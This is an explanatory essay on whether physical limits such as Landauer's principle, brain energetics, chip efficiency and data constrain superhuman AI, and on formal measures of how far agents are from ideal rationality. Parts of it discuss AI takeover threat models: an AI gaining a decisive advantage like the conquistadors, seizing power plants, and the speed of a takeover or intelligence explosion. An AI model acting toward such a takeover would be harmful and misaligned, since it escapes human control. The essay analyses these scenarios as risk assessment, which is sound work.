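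Even in a computer, the number of bits erased per FLOP is not fixed. A machine that combines two 8-bit numbers into a third and discards the originals erases at least eight bits, but an efficient conventional circuit for multiplying them erases 512. Estimating the brain's efficiency requires knowing how many bits a synaptic event needs to erase, which nobody knows. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) worked out two very different estimates, which are in the first and last rows of this table.

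| Assumption about what the brain has to erase | Erasures needed per second | How far 20 watts exceeds the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for each spike a neuron fires | 10^11 | 70 billion times |
| One bit for each spike that arrives at a synapse | 10^14 | 70 million times |
| Eight bits for each of 10^15 FLOPs | 8 × 10^15 | 800,000 times |
| 512 bits for each of 10^15 FLOPs | 5 × 10^17 | 13,000 times |
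| One bit for each FLOP in a detailed electrical model of every synapse | 10^21 | 7 times |

The first row comes from a simple mathematical model in which a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. The last row assumes that capturing what a synapse does requires a detailed simulation, with 1,200 FLOPs per synapse every millisecond. Sandberg gave an excess of about 17 for this case, rather than 7, because he used too low a value for Landauer's minimum at body temperature. He also mentions a simplified model that needs only 13 FLOPs, which would raise the excess from 7 to about 650.

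The brain could get around the limit of 7 × 10^21 erasures by computing reversibly, but Carlsmith considers this very unlikely. The brain's parts are large and warm, and it relies on chemicals that create entropy as they diffuse. A typical spike in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, releases more than 10 billion kT of heat. Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher, told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might still be close to reversible.

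The physicist David Wolpert, whom Open Philanthropy consulted for Carlsmith's report, thought that applying Landauer's principle to the brain correctly was a subtle problem that would take a large research project. He expected the simple calculation to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses complicated machinery, probably very far from the limits of efficiency, to send a single bit. The figure of 7 × 10^21 is therefore best read as an upper bound on erasures, and the true number may be far lower.

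### Yudkowsky's half a million

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could do the same computation as a brain with far less energy, in a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another essay by Cannell. Yudkowsky wrote that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel molecule ATP, may be close to 100 percent efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to work on it. Brains are much newer, and they have to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of each stretch of nerve fiber before it can carry another fast spike. He concluded that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, which Cannell rounds to six orders of magnitude.

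The pumping uses a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2012 energy budget for the cortex by Howarth and colleagues, which assigns 44 percent of the energy to synapses, 16 percent to spikes and 15 percent to keeping neurons at their resting voltage. The remaining 25 percent goes to upkeep unrelated to signaling. But these figures don't measure how much of that energy a better design could save.

Yudkowsky's factor is close to the 800,000 in the table's third row, so it is reasonable if a synapse does something as simple as discarding a few bits. Cannell mainly objects that a synapse does more than that.

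### The price of a synapse

In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies the strength of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The number of ions that cross the receiving neuron's membrane represents the result. This is analog computation, in which a physical quantity represents a number.

Analog precision takes a lot of energy because the ions cross at random. If N ions cross on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels (eight bits) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell estimates 100,000 ions at 0.1 electronvolts (eV) each, so one multiplication takes 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. That is about 540,000 times Landauer's minimum for a single bit, almost exactly Yudkowsky's factor. If Cannell is right, multiplying with ions requires most of the energy that Yudkowsky counted as waste.

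*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, points out that no law of physics requires multiplication to be analog. A digital machine that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and then discarded them would have to erase only 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 eV. That figure is correct if every intermediate step is reversible. An ordinary digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors to do the multiplication, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. At 1 eV per transistor, it would use 3,000 eV, not counting wires, so conventional digital hardware would not save much.

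Cannell's assumption of eight-bit synapses is more open to question. He cites measurements in which synapses in one brain region averaged about five bits of precision. Each extra bit requires four times as many ions, so a five-bit synapse needs a sixty-fourth as much energy as an eight-bit one. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, but that depends on how many such synapses there are.

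### The price of wiring

Cannell also argues that much of the energy has to go into moving information. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometer long, each of which must dissipate 0.1 to 1 eV for every bit that passes. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometers of wiring. At an average of 10 bits per second, the wiring would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

If spikes used the same share of energy in the whole brain as they do in the cortex, they would use about 3 watts, which is 3 to 30 times Cannell's minimum. This roughly fits his claim that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit. But if the average wire carried only one bit per second, the minimum would be ten times lower and the gap ten times larger.

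The energy budget gives less support to Cannell's claim that wiring uses most of the energy. Synapses use 44 percent of the cortex's energy, while spikes and resting voltage together use 31 percent. These figures don't fully separate wiring from computation, because synapses both transmit signals and compute with them. Cannell's own calculation finds that wiring and computation use about equal amounts of energy.

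The reply's objection to the wiring argument is that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy that set it in motion is recoverable when it stops. Superconducting wires and beams of light can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell considered both impractical inside a chip, because superconductors need cooling and light's wavelength is too long for such small spaces. A commenter mentioned research at Berkeley on optical links that might use about 6,000 eV per bit. By Cannell's figures, these would save energy on any connection longer than 6 to 60 micrometers. Cannell thought they might halve a chip's energy use but were unlikely to cut it tenfold.

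His formula matches the wires in existing chips well. It describes wires, engineered or evolved, that lose their signal energy as heat, and is not a law of thermodynamics.

### Reliability and size

The dispute over reliability concerns a factor of about 50 in the energy needed per bit. Cannell argues that kT ln 2 is enough only for an extremely slow or unreliable erasure, and that a fast, reliable bit needs about 1 eV. The reply to Cannell is that a machine can recover most of the energy that keeps a bit stable, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat.

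The experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this answer on reliability, though Cannell is right that speed takes extra energy and that ordinary chips do not recover the energy they put in. Even if his full factor of 50 were right, it would explain less than two of Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude.

Cannell's conclusion also takes the brain's size as given. Shorter wires use less energy, and he estimates that the brain could be 10 to 100 times narrower. He argues that it would then overheat, and calculates that at the same power a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 K. This calculation assumes that the brain loses heat by radiation. A commenter objected that blood cools the brain by direct contact, and that a colder liquid would carry away more heat. Cannell doubted that any coolant could remove enough heat through such a small surface. They did not resolve the disagreement,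 though Cannell did not consider the point central.

### Which limit?

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different limits. In the comments on the reply, Cannell agreed he should have written that the brain is near the limits for "conventional computation", meaning computers that erase bits freely and lose their signal energy as heat. He accepted that reversible computers could eventually do better.

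The reply is therefore right about thermodynamics, and Landauer's principle does not show that the brain is close to optimal. Cannell's narrower claim may be right to within a factor of ten or a hundred, but it depends on rough estimates of synaptic precision and data rates. It has also had little expert scrutiny. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a post by a reader who was impressed by the analysis but could not judge it, offered money for an in-depth review.

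### What follows if either side is right

If Yudkowsky is right, a machine could in principle do the brain's computation on 40 millionths of a watt, or half a million times as much computation on 20 watts. Cannell took up the question because six orders of magnitude of spare efficiency would leave room for perhaps two decades of hardware improvement after machines matched the brain, and advanced AI might make those improvements much faster.

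If Cannell is right, conventional machines can't get much more brain-like computation out of each watt than the brain does. That would slow the AI progress that comes from better hardware, but developers could still use more power. An electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts, enough for a hundred brains. One commenter noted that our ancestors' food supply limited the brain's power use and childbirth limited its size, but neither constraint applies to a machine. Extra power can also increase speed. By Cannell's figures, a machine that worked like the brain but a million times faster would need 10 megawatts, which is expensive but physically possible.

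Energy efficiency is also a poor guide to the quality of the brain's algorithms. However efficient neurons are, people use extremely wasteful methods for some tasks. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes a vast number of spikes, while a computer does it in a single operation. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer takes a fraction of a second.

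Cannell believes that the brain's algorithms are efficient too, at least for tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. He points out that artificial neural networks trained on images develop features similar to those in the visual cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineers have found the same good solution. He admits that this argument is weaker than the one about energy. A commenter objected that people differ far more in ability than in how efficiently their brains use energy, so most brains must be running software well short of the best possible. Cannell attributed the differences to small variations in the brain that compound with different experiences. Under either explanation, some people think much better than others on about the same 20 watts, so a limit on computation per watt does not determine how good the thinking can be.

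## Whether physical limits constrain superhuman AI in practice

Many people who worry about AI think the physical limits are too high to matter. They argue that physics allows far more computation than human thought requires, that the danger from an AI depends on its advantage over people rather than on how close it comes to the limits, and that an AI could gain a dangerous advantage while still far below those limits.

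### Testing the argument

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Soares and Yudkowsky write that physics permits minds that think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions) of times faster than humans". Such minds would never need to sleep, and they could copy themselves and trade experiences. They think an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being much better than people in only one or two respects. They compare such an AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other societies although their brains were no different.

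The first premise holds for speed and for computation per kilogram. Researchers dispute how close the brain's energy efficiency is to the physical limit, but a machine no more efficient than a brain can still draw more power.

The second premise is reasonable too, although the conquistadors are a weak example. Smallpox and many local allies helped them, so their victory doesn't show how much an intellectual advantage helps by itself. Still, the outcome of a contest depends on how the two sides compare, and the winner doesn't have to be near a physical limit, just as AlphaGo won without playing perfectly.

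Physics can't establish the third premise, because engineers may be unable to build what the laws of nature allow. Soares and Yudkowsky also say that machines "could get near those limits", which is much stronger than their argument requires. It requires only that present technology, or whatever replaces it, can improve enough to surpass human ability at the tasks that matter.

### How much room is left

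*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far effective compute could grow. Forethought, a research organization, published it as a "rough research note" and warned that it had less confidence in the methods and conclusions. The estimates leave out regulation, diminishing returns and other obstacles that could stop growth much earlier.

The largest estimate that doesn't depend on capturing the Sun's energy is for software, at about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts from the computation a person needs for a lifetime of learning, which Forethought puts at 10^24 FLOPs. This matches Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOPs per second over about 30 years. Forethought then compares the person with GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025. It guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOPs, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as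 large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each computation by GPT-6 were as useful as one by a human brain, the brain would be learning with five orders of magnitude less computation.

Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is not a perfect learner either. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, their study material could be much better, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

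OpenAI began releasing a GPT-6 model in September 2026, but the figure for its training is still a guess. If the true figure is ten times lower, the first five orders of magnitude become four. The second part of the estimate is even more uncertain, because its upper and lower ends differ by a factor of a million.

Forethought estimates that the energy efficiency of chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer limit. It assumes ten bit erasures for each 8-bit FLOP, slightly more than the minimum of eight. Under Landauer's principle, that gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOPs per joule, three million times the 10^13 that chips could achieve in early 2025.

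Ten erasures per FLOP is very few for a conventional chip. If each FLOP takes 512 erasures, as in an ordinary multiplying circuit, and each erasure uses 60 times Landauer's minimum for reliability, the limit falls to about 10^16 FLOPs per joule, only a thousand times the 2025 level. Forethought also cites the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates that the present type of chip could improve roughly 200-fold. Most of the six orders of magnitude therefore depend on a new kind of hardware, and reversible computers could go further still.

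The last estimate is of how much the number of chips could grow. According to Forethought, AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. It supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together, these would allow about five orders of magnitude more chips. Humanity uses around 20 trillion watts, so 3,000 times as much would be roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing the Sun's entire output in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

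Adding these up, Forethought gets 12 orders of magnitude from better software alone, 18 with better chips as well, 23 with solar power on Earth, and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Even if each part is too high by several orders of magnitude, a lot of room for growth remains. But these are estimates of effective compute, not of how much smarter a machine would become by using it.

### The energy for a lifetime of learning

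On these estimates, a 2025 chip performing 10^13 FLOPs per joule would need 10^11 joules, or about 28 megawatt-hours, to do the 10^24 FLOPs of a human lifetime of learning. That is about five times the 5.6 megawatt-hours that a 20-watt brain uses in 32 years. At Forethought's limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOPs per joule, the same computation would take about 9 watt-hours, roughly what an LED bulb uses in an hour.

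Chips have probably improved somewhat since then. In *But won't we run out of data*, another page of their book's supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky say that leading AI hardware has been getting 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency would reach about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule in October 2026, and the lifetime would take 16 megawatt-hours.

The largest AI data centers of 2026 have a power capacity of about one gigawatt. Even with 2025 chips, a data center of that size would draw enough energy every 100 seconds for a human lifetime of learning. This assumes that its chips always run at full capacity and that cooling takes no power, so a realistic time would be several times longer.

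Developers don't yet know how to write a program that learns as much as a human does using that much energy. Forethought guesses that GPT-6 would need 10^29 FLOPs, which would occupy the same data center for nearly four months. The difference between 100 seconds and four months comes entirely from software. If the estimate of 10^24 FLOPs is about right, machines running software as efficient as a human learner would already come close to a human's energy budget.

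### The energy case against superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence built from present-day semiconductors would need far more power than any country can generate. Their estimate takes the form

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

Here E_brain is the brain's power, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same computation. G is the number of people the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The paper sets s to 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

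Stiefel and Coggan took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer used about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, and needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts. They divided this by 12 watts, multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than a brain, and arrived at 2.7 × 10^13.

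Surpassing one person would then take about 10^15 watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing all eight billion people together would take about 8 × 10^24 watts, or 2 percent of the Sun's output. The calculation contains an arithmetic error, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2.3 × 10^8, not the stated 9 × 10^8. Correcting it cuts both results to a quarter, which is still far too much power for anyone to supply.

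The main weakness is using a detailed simulation as the standard. At the stated speed, the supercomputer would do about 4 × 10^23 FLOPs to simulate each second of human brain activity. Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the brain is about 400 million times lower. The table shows the power needed to match one brain under his estimates, at the efficiency of 2025 chips, at 200 times that efficiency, and at Forethought's limit.

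| FLOPs per second to match a brain | 2025 chips | 200 times better | Forethought's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of plausible range) | 1 W | 0.005 W | 0.0000003 W |
| 10^15 (central estimate) | 100 W | 0.5 W | 0.00003 W |
| 10^17 (high end of plausible range) | 10 kW | 50 W | 0.003 W |
| 10^21 (less than 10 percent chance of needing more) | 100 MW | 500 kW | 33 W |

Even in the last row, a large data center could power the equivalent of several brains. With the central estimate, the power needed to surpass everyone on Earth by a factor of three falls from 8 × 10^24 watts to 2.4 × 10^12. That is still about twice the generating capacity of the United States, so part of the argument still holds. On present chips, nobody could run a machine with the combined computing power of all human brains. Chips 200 times better would reduce the power needed to about 12 gigawatts.

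Stiefel and Coggan anticipated the objection that an AI need not copy the brain. They accept that a machine could leave out biological detail, and mention a thousandfold saving, but insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation. They also call their estimate a lower bound, because the simulation omits much of what goes on inside cells. They don't count success at chess or writing as evidence against them, because they think only the highest and most adaptable human abilities, including agency, would show equivalent intelligence. But they assume that equal intelligence requires equal computation, which is the point in dispute.

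The assumption that a superintelligence has to outdo all of humanity combined is also doubtful. Eight billion people do not work on a single plan, and most of their thinking goes into their own lives. A machine competing with a company or an army would have to outthink only the people involved. Stiefel and Coggan's own factor of three also weakens their argument. If a brain three times larger accounts for the difference between chimpanzees and people, a machine as efficient as a brain could be superhuman on 36 watts.

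In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg had answered a similar argument by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss claimed that a computer with the processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that computers' efficiency would have to double 40 times, taking about 120 years, for them to match the brain's power use. Sandberg calculated that average computers of the time could perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second on 10 terawatts, which is more than most estimates of the brain's computing power. He also noted that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, rather than every three as Krauss assumed, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. If each operation is one FLOP, chips from 2025 could match that rate of computation on 40 megawatts.

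Sandberg's more general objection is that people and machines need not use the same amount of energy for the same task. Computers could already transcribe speech fairly well when he wrote. Speech is a small part of what a brain does, but hardly as small as the one part in a hundred billion that Krauss's figures would require. Special-purpose chips can also use 10 to 100 times less energy than general-purpose processors. In Sandberg's view, the brain can think on 20 watts, and nothing rules out a system that needs less. He concludes that estimates of energy use are too imprecise to provide any reassurance about AI.

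### Is hardware already running out of room?

Tim Dettmers (2025), a researcher known for making AI models run on less memory, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who discuss superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that it is physical. He bases his case on how chips work. A chip has to bring data to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. As transistors shrink, the area needed for arithmetic falls faster than the area needed for memory, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip. Engineers could easily add many more arithmetic circuits, but these would sit idle waiting for data.

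Forethought's limit on chips is based on the bits erased in arithmetic and leaves out the energy needed to move data. This is a problem because Cannell's estimates for the brain suggest that moving information can use about as much energy as processing it.

Dettmers also believes that graphics chips, which do most AI computation, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Reducing the numbers from 16 bits to 8, and then to 4, let chips do more operations with the same circuits, so some of the growth in FLOPs per joule comes from making each FLOP simpler. Manufacturers can't repeat this many times, because a number needs at least one bit. He expects that by 2026 or 2027 they will run out of better ways to connect chips into larger systems.

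He thinks progress will soon cost too much. He argues that steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing computation. While chips improved exponentially, developers could get this with roughly steady spending, but now their spending has to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling would continue for only one or two more years, and suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau. AI capabilities have kept rising since then, but this doesn't refute his claim about cost, because spending has risen too.

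Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, disagrees with Dettmers about how much room for improvement is left. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu says that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Full use would make training five times as fast on the same hardware. He adds that the models of late 2025 were built with older chips, so the effect of newer chips had yet to show. A fivefold gain is useful but is less than one order of magnitude, and Dettmers would expect idle circuits if memory is the bottleneck. The gains Fu describes would therefore postpone the limit Dettmers describes but not remove it. Both also stress, in the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, that how much people get from AI agents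 depends on how they use them.

Dettmers's argument is strongest for conventional chips. If their energy efficiency can improve only 200-fold and keeps growing by 40 percent a year, they will reach the limit in about 16 years. If he is right about the last few years, they will fall well short of it. But even their present efficiency may be enough, since by the table's central estimate existing chips can do a brain's worth of computation on 100 watts.

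In a forum comment, tim_dettmers argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation because it would overheat. That would make it hard to fit a brain's worth of computation into a skull-sized machine, but a machine can be as large as a building.

His case also depends on how much software can still improve. He thinks the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is close to the physical optimum, and that new ideas in a crowded field tend to bring small gains. Yet he points out that two small companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, reached the frontier without huge resources. His own *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) gives another example, a small model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in a standard test. It often misspelled the names of functions it was looking for. After he added a program that found the closest real name, it fixed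 7 percent, and further repairs of this kind brought it to 24 percent, close to the 25 percent GPT-4o scored at the time. This improvement required no better chips, though it only helped a weak model catch up with what stronger ones could already do.

### Landauer's limit and a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, an AI improves itself from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within days or weeks. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a 2022 LessWrong post by a user called Noosphere89, argues that Landauer's limit makes this impossible for conventional computers. The post uses Cannell's analysis of the brain to estimate that a personal computer drawing 300 watts could reach at most about ten times the brain's computing power. A much smarter AI would need much more energy, and would have to build or seize power plants to get it. In the comments, Noosphere89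 called the limit a "firebreak" and expected a takeover to take several years.

The post makes an exception for reversible computers, which could avoid the limit, but says quantum computers are the only known kind and are arriving too slowly. The claim about their arrival is a forecast, but the claim that they are the only known kind is wrong, since engineers have built reversible chips from ordinary transistors. Noosphere89 did not consider a slower takeoff safe either, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 30 to 60 percent.

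The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the conclusion rests on a "skyscraper of assumptions", each more doubtful than Landauer's limit. He compared it to arguing that AI is harmless because some task is NP-complete or harder. To show how little the limits matter in practice, he multiplied Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram by Earth's mass and gave the answer as 3 × 10^65. At the end of the comment he gave the correct answer, 3 × 10^75, and asked whether anyone had noticed the error. He argued that nobody can name anything an AI could do with the larger number of operations per second but not with the smaller. He also asked why it would matter if an intelligence explosion took a week instead of a day.

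Noosphere89 answered that Gwern had used the wrong limit, because Landauer's is far stricter for conventional computers. That is true, but Landauer's limit doesn't support the conclusion either. By Forethought's estimate, chips could become three million times more efficient before reaching it. Even the stricter figure of 10^16 FLOPs per joule leaves room for a thousandfold gain, so a machine could do a thousand times more computation without drawing more power.

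The time needed to make better chips and build power plants would slow a takeoff, whatever the thermodynamic limit, because an AI that needed new hardware would have to wait for it. Software improvements wouldn't face this delay. One commenter noted that if current methods waste most of their training computation, an AI could improve by wasting less. Another pointed out that Noosphere89 had assumed a fixed relationship between computation and ability, which a better design could change.

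### Nearer limits

An AI could stop improving long before it came near any physical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six ceilings that might end a period of rapid self-improvement.

| What sets the ceiling | Why improvement might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unfair game, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents |
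| Resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding to others is slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of computation than some other method |
| Training data | Available data contain little about many skills, especially those people can't put into words |
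| The first system | Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stall it before any of the other ceilings |

Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the first of these, and then describe the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. If it ended at one of the others, the AI could be much less capable. Different explosions might also end at different levels.

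Current technology may hit its ceiling before reaching the limits estimated above. The present type of chip may have room for a 200-fold gain, while Forethought's limit allows a three-million-fold gain. For software, the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude covers the possible gain from any learning method, and neural networks might achieve only part of it.

More computation may not help at all with some tasks. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. He thinks performance may level off on tasks without such a check, and that even unlimited effective compute might not make current designs good at everything.

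Soares and Yudkowsky expect developers to overcome the shortage of data. In *But won't we run out of data*, they argue that people learn from far less data than AI systems do, so more efficient methods must be possible. They make the same argument about energy, since a person runs on about 100 watts. The human example is good evidence that neither data nor energy permanently keeps machines below the human level. It doesn't show how long the better methods will take to find, and it is weaker evidence of how far beyond the human level they would reach.

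No one knows how high any of Ord's six ceilings is. A ceiling far below the physical limits could still be far above human ability, as it already is in chess. A ceiling would make people safer only if it stopped AI before AI gained a dangerous advantage, and no one has shown that any of the six would.

Ord also describes a limit on how fast an AI can improve, which he thinks is particularly likely. He uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of self-improvement takes. In a simple model by Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let it double their speed again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks toward zero, which he considers very unlikely. Designing a new way to print chips can take decades, and improving how a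 model is trained takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

Growth can still be very fast with a minimum generation time. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude in software amount to about 40 doublings. Soares and Yudkowsky cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, 40 doublings would take about 27 years. If AI took over the research and each doubling took a minimum time of one month, they would take a little over three years. If the minimum were a week, they would take about nine months.

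## How to measure the distance from ideal rationality

An AI's lead over people and its distance from ideal rationality are separate quantities. In tic-tac-toe, a careful ten-year-old plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. In Go, machines overtook the best professionals about ten years ago, but nobody knows how they would fare against a perfect player. A match against a person is enough to measure the lead, but measuring the distance requires knowing what an ideally rational agent would have done in the same position, which is usually unknown.

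### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that covers every kind of task. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. This includes games of chance, because the program only has to supply the probability of each outcome. V_μ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. As in AIXI, each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

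*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same idea, explains that the weights are unequal because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. The score lies between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest score of any agent, so an agent's distance from the ideal is AIXI's score minus the agent's score.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that simple environments almost completely determine the score. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8, the other with a 13-bit program and a weight of 1/8,192. An agent that did perfectly in the simple one and earned nothing in the complicated one would score only about 0.1% below the maximum. Running a hospital takes far more than 13 bits to describe, so an agent could in principle fail at most of what people care about and still score close to AIXI.

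Like AIXI, the score depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching languages changes the length of each program by no more than a fixed number of bits, so they picked one language. But adding 20 bits divides an environment's weight by about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent there is a language in which it scores almost as high as possible. They also proved that an AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum in another. The languages in these proofs are contrived, but there is no neutral language.

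Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and estimates it by testing agents on a random sample of short programs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula also works for a narrower set of environments. A narrower set makes testing easier, but the result describes only the agent's ability in that set.

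### Are humans already near the top?

If intelligence has a maximum, it cannot grow forever, which at face value rules out an intelligence explosion. In 2012, Hutter asked how close people already are to that maximum. If they are very close, a machine with enormous computing power but similar senses and means of acting would be more intelligent than people, but they could still understand it. Such machines would differ mainly in speed and in how much information they had. People could record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion.

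He doubted that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, though he offered one reason to think they might be. Behavior that once seemed irrational often turns out to be sensible when one identifies the right goal. But dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and the difference is not just speed. He saw no good reason to think that this progression stops near the human level.

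The fact that people's behavior looks optimal for some goal is only weak evidence that they are close to ideally rational, because with enough freedom in choosing the goal, almost any behavior looks optimal. Go provides more direct evidence that people fall short. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to none. The best human players were therefore a long way from perfect at a game that people had studied for more than two thousand years. These results don't show how far people are from perfect at other tasks.

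Hutter suggested that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage on the Legg–Hutter scale might determine which of them survive or hold power. He compared this to races won by a split second, but admitted that the analogy was weak.

### The choice of scale

How large the gap looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagined a chess program whose score I rises steadily toward 1, the score of perfect play. Once the program is close to 1, it can never improve by much on this scale. Measuring its intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead would rank all programs in the same order, but the program's score would grow without limit.

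Hutter found the original scale more plausible, since an extra 0.001 seems like only a slight improvement. Whether it is slight depends on the task. If an agent gets each step of a job right with probability I, and errors are independent, then its first mistake comes, on average, at step 1/(1 − I).

| Probability of getting a step right | Average steps to the first mistake | Chance of 500 steps without a mistake |
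|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 95% |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly matters in a one-step job. In a 500-step job that a single mistake would ruin, it raises the chance of success from under 1% to about 61%, assuming mistakes are independent.

Ord similarly points out that a system's average time between failures can go to infinity, while the percentage of answers it gets right can only reach 100. He applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress that compares tasks by how long they take skilled people, developed by the testing organization METR. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, but it could still be poor at skills the test leaves out, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

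Ord also uses chess ratings as an example. Elo, the usual rating, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rises linearly, but its underlying strength grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Ord sees no agreement on which scale is more natural, or even on whether the question has an answer. Calling an AI "halfway" to ideal rationality therefore means little without a scale and a reason for using it.

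### Bounded optimality

Every real machine falls short of AIXI, but in 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run. For a machine M in an environment E, that program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

which means the program l, among all those that fit on M, for which the expected utility V is highest. The time the program takes counts against it, because the world keeps changing while the machine thinks.

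"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" gives the example of a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten postal codes. Slower recognition programs make fewer mistakes, but the machine has to decide where each letter goes before a deadline. The bounded-optimal program best balances speed and accuracy. It misreads some letters, yet its distance from bounded optimality is zero because no other program would do better on that machine.

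The two standards can rank agents in opposite orders. A pocket computer might run the best chess program that fits into its memory and still lose to most club players. A program in a large data center might beat every human player and yet make poor use of the hardware. The pocket computer is further from perfect play, but only the data center could play better with different software.

An agent's distance from bounded optimality is therefore the more relevant measure of how far better software could take it. This distance is hard to measure because there are too many possible programs to try them all. Russell and Subramanian could identify bounded-optimal programs only for simple machines. For more complicated machines, they suggested a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program if its own machine were faster by some constant factor.

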